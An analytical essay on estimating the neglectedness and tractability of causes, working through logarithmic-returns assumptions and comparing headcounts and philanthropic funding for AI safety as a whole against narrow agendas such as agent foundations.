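Some approaches can solve only part of a problem, however much is spent on them. Vaccines won't prevent injuries from road accidents, and technical alignment research can't remove all the risk from AI if some developers decline to use its results. Dung and Mai include this refusal among their seven conditions, describing it as an unwillingness to accept the cost of making a system safe. An approach could also turn out to achieve nothing.

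This matters for the formula because importance is the value of solving the whole problem. Suppose an approach can solve at most 20% of a problem, and doubling its budget achieves a tenth of that. The doubling then solves 2% of the problem. An analyst who assumes that a doubling solves 10% of the problem overstates the value of a dollar fivefold, even if the spending figure is correct. If there is also an even chance that the approach achieves nothing, the overstatement is tenfold.

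An analyst who examines the problem without mentioning any approach still faces the difficulty, because the money has to go to a specific line of work. The analyst can either count only the share of the problem that this work could solve as importance, or keep the importance of the whole problem and reduce tractability. In the discussion of *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, an ALLFED author also noted that different solutions may solve different percentages of a problem.

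A limit can matter to a large donor even if it doesn't affect a small one. Suppose that line B from the earlier example can never have more than a 15% chance of success. If the logarithmic curve holds up to that point, B reaches the limit at a budget of about $27 million. A donor with $1 million can ignore the limit. A donor who gives $100 million, assuming the curve continues, would expect to raise B's chance to 22%, but the last $83 million would have no effect on it.

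An organisation can reach its own limits well before it reaches the limits of its approach. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Why we look at the limiting factor instead of the problem scale* reports that scale has proved quite a poor guide to how promising an area is, because every organisation eventually meets a limiting factor that makes it hard to grow faster. If a charity will never reach more than a million people, it makes little difference whether the problem affects ten million or a billion.

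### Why importance scores can add up to more than the whole

When a result requires several pieces, an analyst can credit each piece with the whole value, since the result would be lost without it. If A and B must both succeed to produce something worth 100, the analyst might give each an importance of 100, for a total of 200.

The same arithmetic applies when epidemiologists attribute diseases to causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year. The rate is 12 among people who smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 1 among those who do neither. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk, it would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12,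 or 67%. The two shares add up to 142%.

Removing both causes would prevent 11 cases, not 17, because six cases require both causes and are counted twice. Rothman and Greenland explain that the sum of the shares attributable to different causes has no upper limit. They describe a dispute from the 1970s over a claim that workplace exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other factors, and argued that not enough remained. Rothman and Greenland call this a fallacy, because the same case can have several causes. It would be equally wrong to say that a piece of a problem can't be important because other pieces already account for the full value of a solution.

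For rival approaches, the scores can add up to less than the value of the whole. With the chances of success in the earlier example, A and B as rivals have an expected value of 37. Losing A would reduce it by 27 and losing B would reduce it by 7, a total of 34. The remaining 3 comes from cases in which both succeed, where losing only one would do no harm. If A and B must both succeed, the expected value is only 3, and losing either would lose all of it, so the two losses add up to 6.

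An analyst can give each required piece an importance of 100, as long as they also multiply by the chance that the other pieces succeed. Without that step, an extra $1 million for B appears to be worth 0.5 instead of 0.15. The error grows quickly with the number of pieces. If a result requires ten pieces, each with an even chance of success, the chance that the other nine all succeed is about 1 in 500, so ignoring it overstates the value of work on the tenth by a factor of about 500. Work on a piece that almost everyone neglects may therefore achieve very little, because the other pieces are unlikely to succeed.

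The double counting can also mislead donors who choose separately. *Shapley values* (2019) discusses a case in which Alice and Bob each have $1,000. If both give to project P, the world gains 15 units of benefit, but neither gift achieves anything without the other. Each donor can therefore correctly say that all 15 units depended on their gift. If Alice gives to Q and Bob to R instead, each gift produces 10 units, for a total of 20. Donors who compare 15 with 10 will both choose P, and the world will be 5 units worse off.

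The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could join. In project P, the first to give adds nothing and the second adds 15, so each gets credit for 7.5, and the credits add up to the correct total. Since 7.5 is less than the 10 each would get credit for at Q, both donors would now choose Q, the better plan. But if Bob has already given to P and can't take the money back, Alice's $1,000 will produce 15 units there and 10 at Q, and the Shapley value would wrongly lead her to choose Q.

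## Whether logarithmic returns can hold for a field and for its parts

In the earlier example, lines A and B each had logarithmic returns, but a result that required both did not, because the product of two logarithmic curves isn't logarithmic. So an analyst who divides by resources both for a whole field and for a narrower field inside it may be relying on two assumptions that can't both be true.

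### The same ignorance at two levels

The reason to expect logarithmic returns from work on a single problem is that nobody knows how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a spending threshold. Spending less achieves nothing, and reaching the threshold solves the problem completely. For a problem like building an economical fusion reactor, people can't estimate the threshold even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test for this level of uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no range from X to 10X should have more than a 30% chance of containing the threshold.

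A simple way to represent this is log-uniform difficulty, which gives every order of magnitude within a range the same probability. If the threshold lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

Every doubling of spending, z, adds the same amount to the chance of success, so expected returns are logarithmic. If difficulty runs from 1 to 1,000,000, the chance of success is u, the fraction of those six orders of magnitude that spending has covered. A budget of 1,000 covers three of the six, so it gives a chance of 0.5.

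Suppose the analyst now sees that the problem has two parts, but has no idea how hard either is. It seems natural to make the same assumption about each part, with difficulty again running from 1 to 1,000,000. If the two difficulties are independent and each part receives the same budget, the chance of success is u² when the solution requires both parts and 1 − (1 − u)² when either one is enough.

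| Budget for each part | One problem | Two required parts | Two alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.17 for the single problem, 0.19 for the required parts and 0.14 for the alternatives. These gains are close, but the curves differ far more at the ends. The last tenfold increase adds 0.31 for the required parts and only 0.03 for the alternatives, and the first tenfold increase reverses those figures. Another range would not make all three curves logarithmic, because u² is curved everywhere. Two parts cost twice as much as one, but this doesn't matter much. If they share a budget of 1,000, the chances are 0.20 for the required parts and 0.70 for the alternatives.

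Finer divisions make the conflict worse. With ten required parts, a budget of 100,000 for each gives only a 16% chance of success, so 84% of the probability lies in the last order of magnitude. Even with two required parts, the last order of magnitude has a probability of 31%, which narrowly fails Cotton-Barratt's test. An analyst can therefore be ignorant enough about each part to pass the test and still have a definite expectation that the whole will be hard.

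Cotton-Barratt admits that the log-uniform assumption is "never exactly true" and offers it as an approximation near the current level of spending. That is a fair defence of the curve's shape, since the returns in every column are nearly logarithmic over a single doubling. But tractability still depends on whether the problem is treated as a whole or divided into parts. With 10 already spent on each part, doubling the budget adds 5 percentage points to the chance of solving the single problem, 2 points if two parts must both be solved, and 8 points if solving either of two parts is enough.

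These figures are the chances as judged before any work began. If people have spent 1,000 on each part and the problem is still unsolved, the chance that the next tenfold increase solves it is 33% for the single problem, 26% for required parts and 56% for alternatives. Alternatives gain the least from this increase when judged from the start, but the most once we know the earlier effort failed. Whether an analyst assumes ignorance about the whole problem or about its parts can therefore change a ranking as well as an estimate.

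Two exceptions that Cotton-Barratt gives for a single problem have the same structure. In one, a task of unknown difficulty includes a repetitive part that is certain to cost 1,000. With the range used above, doubling the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 then adds half of the total chance of success, and the next doubling adds only 8 percentage points. In the other, a slow but certain method would cost 100,000. The chance of success rises logarithmically to 0.83 as the budget approaches that amount, then jumps to 1.

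The conflict doesn't arise for independent parts such as malaria and tuberculosis, whose benefits add up. It also largely disappears if one part accounts for nearly all the difficulty, because the whole is then about as hard as that part. Cotton-Barratt thinks this may often happen with research questions.

Correlation between the parts has a similar effect. If two parts are always equally hard, the same budget solves both, and all three columns of the table become u. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models someone who divides effort among several approaches to one problem. The problem's unknown difficulty determines how quickly good approaches succeed, so a failure may mean either that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. Because the approaches share this difficulty, a second one adds less than the table suggests.

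### An old objection to equal probabilities

Giving every order of magnitude the same probability is a version of the principle of indifference, under which we should treat alternatives as equally probable if we know of no reason to favour one over another. John Maynard Keynes, who coined the name in 1921, was critical of the principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). The classic objection is that the probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

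Joseph Bertrand developed this objection in the nineteenth century, and Van Fraassen's *Indifference* illustrates it with a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. If we spread probability evenly over edge lengths, the chance that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the area of a side, which can be up to 4 cm², the chance is 1/4, and if we spread it evenly over volume, which can be up to 8 cm³, it is 1/8. All three answers are about the same cubes, because a cube with a 1 cm edge has sides of 1 cm² and a volume of 1 cm³.

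At a budget of 1,000, the chances of success are also 1/2 for one problem, 1/4 for two required parts and 1/8 for three. The formulas are the same, since if every area is equally likely, the chance that the edge is at most a fraction u of its maximum is u². In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel traces the contradiction in Bertrand's own problem to the problem being ill-posed in a technical sense. Asking how hard a problem is, given complete ignorance, seems ill-posed in much the same way until someone specifies whether the ignorance is about the whole or its parts.

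Log-uniform distributions remove one kind of arbitrariness. If the edge length of a cube were log-uniform between some minimum and 2 cm, its area and volume would be log-uniform too, and all three descriptions would give the same answer. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) addresses a similar problem with time. In its example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate chances from past trials, gives a 2/3 probability of another quiet decade if the decade counts as one trial, but 11/21 if each year counts as a trial. The paper instead starts from a log-uniform distribution, so the choice between years and decades no longer matters.

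Dividing a problem into parts is different from changing the units. Van Fraassen splits the principle of indifference into two rules, one for spreading probability evenly and one for assuming independence, and shows that they agree. If height and weight are each spread evenly and are independent, every combination of the two is equally likely. Likewise, if the difficulties of two parts are independent and each is log-uniform (spread evenly on a logarithmic scale), every combination is equally likely on that scale. But when both parts are required and have equal budgets, success depends on the harder one, and the larger of the two difficulties isn't log-uniform in any units.

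An analyst who knows that a problem has two parts can use that evidence to decide whether to assume ignorance about the whole problem or about each part. Davidson faced this choice in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), which forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Applied to AGI as a whole, his method implied that the first year of research was more likely to succeed than any later year. In one extension of the model, he treated AGI as several independent achievements and applied the method to each, which lowered the chance of success in the early years and raised it later.

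Davidson argues that a model of the whole is accurate only if its parts are highly correlated, and that a model with separate parts is better if even two of them are independent. By that standard, an analyst should assume ignorance about the parts whose difficulties are roughly independent and derive the curve for the whole from them. Davidson calls full independence fairly unrealistic, but notes that only two parts need to be approximately independent.

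The number of parts mattered less once Davidson made every version of the model give the same chance of success within the first hundred years. With his central setting, the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, was 4.2% with one part, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The forecasts are old, but the small gaps between them suggest settling the overall chance of success first and then choosing assumptions about the parts that agree with it. The forecasts are similar partly because Davidson's versions assume only that at least one part is unfinished. Knowing that several parts remain unsolved could have lowered the chance.

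### Fields with many problems

A field can also have logarithmic returns when its parts don't. Suppose a field contains two equally valuable problems with equal budgets. One problem's difficulty is log-uniform from 1 to 1,000, and the other's is log-uniform from 1,000 to 1,000,000. All expected progress comes from the easier problem until each has received 1,000, and from the harder one after that. Together, they give the same logarithmic curve as a single problem with difficulty from 1 to 1,000,000, although each yields nothing over half of that range on a logarithmic scale.

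Cotton-Barratt makes a more general argument of this kind for areas with many disparate problems, such as a research field or lobbying for a range of related policies. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, an overview of that work, distinguishes returns to a field from returns to a single question. The distinction matters because a single problem yields all its benefit at once, when it is solved, so its smooth curve describes only what people expect beforehand. In a field with many such problems, the actual results can follow the curve too.

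The argument requires Cotton-Barratt's three assumptions about the problems. Their difficulties must be spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. A problem's difficulty must not be significantly correlated with the benefit of solving it. The benefits also can't be too unequal, since one discovery with a much larger benefit than the rest would make returns jump.

Suppose such a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost about $10 million and ten that cost about $100 million. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve the first ten for $10 million. The next ten cost $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each group brings about the same total benefit, because benefit doesn't depend on difficulty, so each roughly tenfold increase in total spending achieves about as much as the one before.

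Working from the easiest problem to the hardest makes sense for people who know how difficult each problem is but not what it is worth. Cotton-Barratt also considers people who know both and start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to cost. These ratios will also span several orders of magnitude, so returns are again roughly logarithmic over a middle range, though it may be a different one. People who know nothing about the problems would work on all of them in parallel with equal resources. Real fields should fall somewhere between full knowledge and none.

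In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) measured a case in which a collection of problems follows a different curve from the individual problems in it. They used data from language models that had made many attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. On any single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. For example, if one attempt in ten succeeds, the chance of no correct answer is 35% after ten attempts and 12% after twenty.

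Averaged over all the problems, failure fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. (Schaeffer and colleagues measure failure as the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare.) The easy problems are soon solved, and a few very hard ones account for most of the remaining failures. They prove that the average follows a power law only if enough problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt, and those chances are distributed in a particular way. Neither curve is logarithmic, but as in Cotton-Barratt's argument, returns to the collection depend on how difficulty varies across it, so nobody could infer them from the curve for one problem.

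### How close the approximation is

Cotton-Barratt tested the parallel method in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes 1 unit to solve and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes 125. Solving all of them takes about 2,610 units (Cotton-Barratt's total of 2,484 leaves out the last problem). Researchers solve 16 problems with the first 200 units, 58 with the first 1,000 and 81 with the first 2,000.

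If returns were logarithmic, the marginal return after spending 1,000 units would be a fifth of the return after 200. In the spreadsheet it is about a quarter. Doubling spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units should halve the marginal return, but divides it by only about 1.4. Cotton-Barratt then extended the list to 200 problems, again with each costing 5% more than the last, so the hardest costs over 16,000 units. With this longer list, the same doubling divides the marginal return by 1.9.

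The difference comes from how many problems are left. After 2,000 units, the smaller field has only 19 unsolved problems and the larger field has about 150, so each problem in the smaller field receives a larger share of new money and is solved sooner. Cotton-Barratt doubts that fields often run low on problems, because research usually raises new questions as it answers old ones, but allows that it may have happened in the classification of finite simple groups, a branch of mathematics with a definite end.

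*Part 4* of the same series (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also gives some evidence from real fields, comparing the law with data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. Long records like these come from areas that have already solved many problems, so they are weaker evidence about a small field that has solved one or none.

### What happens in a narrow field

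A narrower field contains fewer problems, often with a smaller range of difficulty. Suppose we split Cotton-Barratt's 100 problems into an easy field and a hard field of fifty each, and researchers in both start with the easiest. After 209 units of resources, the easy field has no problems left, so an extra unit achieves nothing, though dividing by resources would still give it a positive value.

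The hard field goes wrong at the other end. Its first problem costs 11.5 units and its second costs 12. If R is spending so far, each extra unit solves about

20 ÷ (R + 229)

problems, compared with 20 ÷ (R + 20) in the undivided field. The constants 229 and 20 are twenty times the cost of the easiest problem in each. They matter less and less as R grows, and the returns approach the one-over-resources rule. But when R is small compared with 229, returns in the hard field are nearly constant. Doubling its budget from 25 to 50 lowers the marginal return by about 9%, not by half.

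An analyst who knows that each doubling of resources solves about fourteen problems in the undivided field might wrongly assume the same for the hard subfield. After researchers there have spent 23.5 units and solved two problems, the analyst would expect another 23.5 units to solve fourteen more, but they would be enough to solve only one more and most of another. The error comes from dividing by a small R, so it is greatest for the fields that look most neglected. If agent foundations consists of a few very hard problems, an estimate based on its small headcount may greatly exaggerate what one more researcher could achieve.

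The exact rate at which returns fall depends on the mix of opportunities. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a response to Cotton-Barratt's model, sorts all possible uses of money by cost-effectiveness, q. It assumes that the amount of money donors could spend at each level is proportional to q raised to some power p, where p is below −1. If donors take the best opportunities first, marginal value falls in proportion to R raised to the power −η, where

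η = 1 ÷ (−p − 1).

Returns are logarithmic only if η = 1, which requires p = −2. Cotton-Barratt's list of equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, has this distribution. Other mixes of problems give other values of η. In 2021 Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's opportunities with η = 0.375. At that value, cutting R to a hundredth multiplies marginal value by 5.6, whereas logarithmic returns would multiply it by 100.

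In reply, Cotton-Barratt still favoured the log-uniform model for the difficulty of finding important research breakthroughs, but thought that other power laws might suit areas with very many slightly effective ways to spend money. Research funding could be such an area, since a donor who advertises will find plenty of mediocre projects. A field might contain both kinds of opportunity, one with η = 1 and the other with η = 0.375. The field's marginal value would then fall almost in inverse proportion to resources while the rare excellent projects lasted, and more slowly once donors had moved on to the mediocre ones.

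## How much is spent on AI safety under wide and narrow definitions

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates how many people at each do so full time. For September 2025, it estimates 604 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. It also files each technical organisation under one category, which gives totals for narrower definitions. Very few people work on agent foundations, so an estimate that divides by their number can change a good deal if a few people are added or removed.

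| Definition | Full-time workers, September 2025 | Neglectedness score | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, including policy | 1,104 | 5.9 | Staff at 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones |
| Technical AI safety | 604 | 6.4 | Staff at the technical organisations |
| Technical alignment, roughly | 478 | 6.6 | The same, without organisations filed under evaluations, security or forecasting |
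| Agent foundations | 8 | 10.2 | Dovetail Research (5), CORAL (2) and Orthogonal (1) |

The scores use 80,000 Hours' staff scale, on which a tenfold difference equals two points. The figure for technical alignment is a rough estimate made by subtraction, because McAleese has no separate category for alignment.

AI safety as a whole has 138 times as many people as agent foundations, a gap of 4.3 points. Leaving out policy narrows the gap by only half a point. Most of the gap (3.6 points) is between technical alignment and agent foundations, so whether policy counts as AI safety hardly affects how neglected agent foundations looks by comparison.

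### How reliable the headcount is

McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations. He looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess of its headcount. At companies he included only teams that work full time on safety, so a researcher who splits the week between safety and other work on language models isn't counted.

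Readers objected that this counts only staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. One, who works on technical safety in academia, said that many groups do such work without using the label, and suggested looking for more of them among Chinese research institutes. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field. His count also includes some people who arguably don't belong. He listed 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work is specifically relevant to governing transformative AI.

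Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising. In 2022 he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his new data show more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering groups that have existed for years, the true figure for 2025 may be 50–100% higher than his count. McAleese attributed part of the revision to his assumption that every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now, which inflates the early years but doesn't affect 2025. Even if the reader is right, the wide total rises to roughly 1,700 to 2,200 and its score falls by at most 0.6 points.

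Small changes in headcount affect the score far more under narrow definitions. McAleese put the Alignment Research Center, which has four people, under "theoretical AI safety research". Moving it to agent foundations would raise that field's count from 8 to 12, which would change its score as much as adding 552 people would change the score for AI safety as a whole.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the work by research agenda instead of by employer. Its entry for agent foundations names eight people, but it has separate entries for closely related work:

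- tiling agents, which are AI systems that modify themselves without losing their goals (1–10 people)
- natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form concepts and whether one mind's can be translated into another's (1–10)
- two strands of research on corrigibility, or making AI systems accept correction (1–10 each)
- the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment (3)

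Counting all of this as agent foundations gives between 15 and 51 people, or slightly fewer, because a few appear under more than one heading. AI safety is then 22 to 74 times as large, and the gap shrinks to between 2.7 and 3.7 points, below the four points at which 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident in a ranking. Arb's ranges are rough, because its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but they include people whom a list of organisations can miss. For example, John Wentworth, whom Arb names under natural abstractions and corrigibility, has no entry in McAleese's list.

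### Staff at companies and in government

The biggest disagreement about the wide total is over AI companies. McAleese counts 90 technical safety researchers there: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. One reader was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind counts were so low, and another thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson got a much higher figure in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's commentary on the column, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, thirteen times McAleese's figure. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain that. Mentat complains that the count doesn't define safety work, and a broader definition probably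 accounts for most of the difference.

Arb estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" do iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. Most of them work in the teams that turn a newly trained model into a product. Some definitions count getting a model to follow instructions as alignment, while others count it as ordinary product development. Replacing McAleese's 90 with these 500 would bring the technical total to about 1,000.

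McAleese's largest government entry is the UK AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff and 25 in governance. DSIT, the British science and technology department, reports in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff. Growth alone may explain the difference between the two technical staff counts.

These corrections all raise the wide total but don't change the figure for agent foundations. Using both Arb's figure for companies and DSIT's for the institute would bring AI safety to about 1,560 people, nearly 200 times as many as agent foundations. The gap would grow from 4.3 points to 4.6.

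### Three totals for one funder

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In 2025 it gave $324 million, $351 million or $409 million to AI safety, depending on what one counts.

In its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, last updated on 1 November), the funding platform Manifund starts from the public grants list of Coefficient Giving's Navigating Transformative AI Fund, which has 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million. Manifund then adds 43 grants worth $85.0 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks, for a total of $409.3 million.

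Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports the third figure, $351 million committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and supporting people in the field). This covers only some of the funder's AI programmes, yet it exceeds the total of the first fund's public list. Manifund concludes that the list is incomplete. For instance, it lacks a $160 million grant that Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026.

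Using the highest of these totals instead of the lowest changes the neglectedness score by only 0.2 points. A much wider boundary could include all of the same funder's giving. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, after raising its giving by more than half, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

The 2025 figures for all the funders in Manifund's bulletin add up to about $566 million. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from a much lower total of $220 million for what it calls strict AI safety. That is less than Coefficient Giving alone reports for its technical, security and fieldbuilding work, so either the strict definition excludes much of that work or the total is too low.

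| Definition | 2025 total | Neglectedness score | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, all listed funders | $566m | 4.5 | Sum of Manifund's figures by funder |
| AI safety, Coefficient Giving | $409m | 4.8 | Public grants from two funds |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, Coefficient Giving | $351m | 4.9 | Commitments, including some that aren't on the public list |
| Transformative AI, Coefficient Giving | $324m | 5.0 | Public grants from one fund |
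| Strict AI safety, all funders | $220m | 5.3 | Chuzeville's baseline |
| Agent foundations | $0.8m–$4m | 8.8–10.2 | Eight people at $100,000 to $510,000 each |

The last row is only inferred from the headcount. The lower cost per person comes from 80,000 Hours' scale, and the higher is $566 million divided by McAleese's 1,104 people.

That division also shows that AI safety scores 5.9 by staff on 80,000 Hours' scale but 4.5 by money, because the field has about five times as much money per person as the scale's two columns imply. Some of the money pays for computing or for several years of work, and some goes to people who aren't on McAleese's list. Anyone who compares AI safety by headcount with another cause by budget could therefore be wrong by more than a point, apart from any error caused by how the causes are defined.

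Manifund's bulletin covers philanthropy but leaves out spending by governments and by companies on their own staff. DSIT's research plans to 2029/30 allot the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025–26 (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound) and £60 million for each of the next four years. If the 373 company staff in Olson's count cost $500,000 each, they would add about $190 million. The total for 2025 would then be around $840 million, almost four times Chuzeville's figure. Across that whole range, the neglectedness score changes by only 1.2 points.

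### Expected giving in 2026

Manifund expects every funder with figures for both years to give more in 2026 than in 2025. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Planned giving on catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; in June it was finalising over $130m in grants |
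| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring material it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Expected grants from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
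| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Extrapolation from grants to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | One year's share of €50m pledged over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Extrapolation from grants to 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Mostly money left by its predecessor |
| **Sum** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The sum counts some money twice. BlueDot Impact, for example, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving and also makes grants of its own. The predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, so that money appears in two rows. Manifund thinks this double counting doesn't change the overall picture, and even removing BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund would lower the 2026 total by less than 4%. Adding governments and companies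 would count more money twice, because the UK AI Security Institute runs a £27 million research fund with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and two of the funders in the table.

What each funder means by AI safety matters more. Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare and work on democracy. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes protection against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes most of its grants to reduce extinction risk from AI, but only 86% of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). That would be about $30 million of its $35 million.

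Timing can also distort the totals. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These grants come to $138 million if counted in the year of commitment, but about $58 million a year if spread evenly over their terms. Relying on the public grants lists would instead make the total too low. By 1 November those lists showed only $287 million from Coefficient Giving's two funds for 2026, although it had committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone.

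### How quickly a claim of neglect goes out of date

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. That sixfold rise in two years would lower the neglectedness score by about 1.6 points. Total giving by the funders in the table rises more than threefold in a single year, which lowers the score from 4.5 to 3.5.

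Staff numbers have grown more slowly. In 2022 McAleese counted 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. The rise from 400 to 1,104 lowers the neglectedness score by 0.9 points, though some of the rise may come from a more thorough search.

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that $10 million to $50 million a year was spent on reducing risks from AI. Manifund's total for 2026 is 37 to 185 times as large, a difference of 3.1 to 4.5 points. Using the 2020 figure today is therefore about as large an error as confusing AI safety with agent foundations. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same work, but no plausible difference in definition would account for most of the gap.

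Fast growth also narrows the gap between annual spending and the cumulative total that Cotton-Barratt's formula uses. Manifund has a grant database, Trace, for estimating that total. *Announcing Trace* put it at $2.8 billion since 2003, and by November 2026 the database had reached $3.5 billion, partly because Manifund keeps adding records. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns on its *Trace* page that they may be inaccurate. Taken at face value, the cumulative total is only about twice the expected giving for 2026, whereas in a field that has long grown at 10% a year it would be eleven times annual spending. If AI safety and such a field had the same annual budget, AI safety would look almost six times as neglected by cumulative spending.

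### Whether the growth reached the narrow agendas

By McAleese's figures, agent foundations has shrunk while the rest of the field has grown. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had ten people in this category until it ended its technical research in 2024. McAleese now lists it as a non-technical advocacy group with five staff. Without those ten researchers, agent foundations falls from 18 people to 8. The institute's remaining staff still count towards AI safety, so its change of direction made the narrow field of agent foundations look more neglected but hardly changed the total for AI safety as a whole.

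*A Genealogy of AI Safety* found a similar shift over a longer period. Foundations and strategy made up 67% of the events it recorded in the field between 2005 and 2013, but only 6% between 2024 and 2026. The amount of work on foundations and strategy may still have risen if the whole field grew more than elevenfold between the two periods.

The sums set aside for narrow theoretical work are small. The Corrigibility Research Fund had awarded $207,000 in 2026 by the end of September, about one part in 9,000 of what Manifund expects all funders to give that year. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than a hundred applicants, and the rest went to prizes for existing work. General funders can support such work too, so the fund's awards aren't all the money for corrigibility. The learning-theoretic agenda, for example, has received money from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing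 Fund and two British government bodies, according to Arb.

In a field this small, one funding decision can noticeably change total spending. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to Wentworth over public statements it found objectionable. It had already paid him a smaller grant.

Spending on theory looks much larger under a somewhat broader definition. The $160 million grant missing from the public list went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. In 2025 Arb listed Irving under "asymptotic guarantees", an agenda that tries to prove that a safety method would work given enough data, training and computing power. Arb estimated that five to ten people were working on it. Timaeus, a research group that started with a $143,000 grant in August 2023, has since merged into Resolution, according to Manifund's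 *Regranting in 2026* (2026). If Resolution's work counts as theory, the field has received a single grant worth far more than a year's pay for everyone Arb lists under the theoretical agendas. There is little sign that the new money has reached agent foundations, which is all that a narrower definition would count.

### What limits the next dollar

If returns are logarithmic, a dollar given in 2026 would do less than a third as much good as one given in 2025, assuming importance and tractability stayed the same. Coefficient Giving doubts that they did. It expects transformative AI sooner than it did before, and thinks money is worth more to organisations now than in two years because they need time to hire and plan. It also reports finding many good opportunities, though as a quickly expanding funder it has a stake in thinking so.

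Money may not be the scarcest resource either. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Manifund estimates that the thirteen funders in the table have about 140 full-time staff for AI safety, or one for every $13 million they expect to give. Grantmaking, a narrow field within AI safety, could therefore be badly short of people even if AI safety as a whole has plenty of money.

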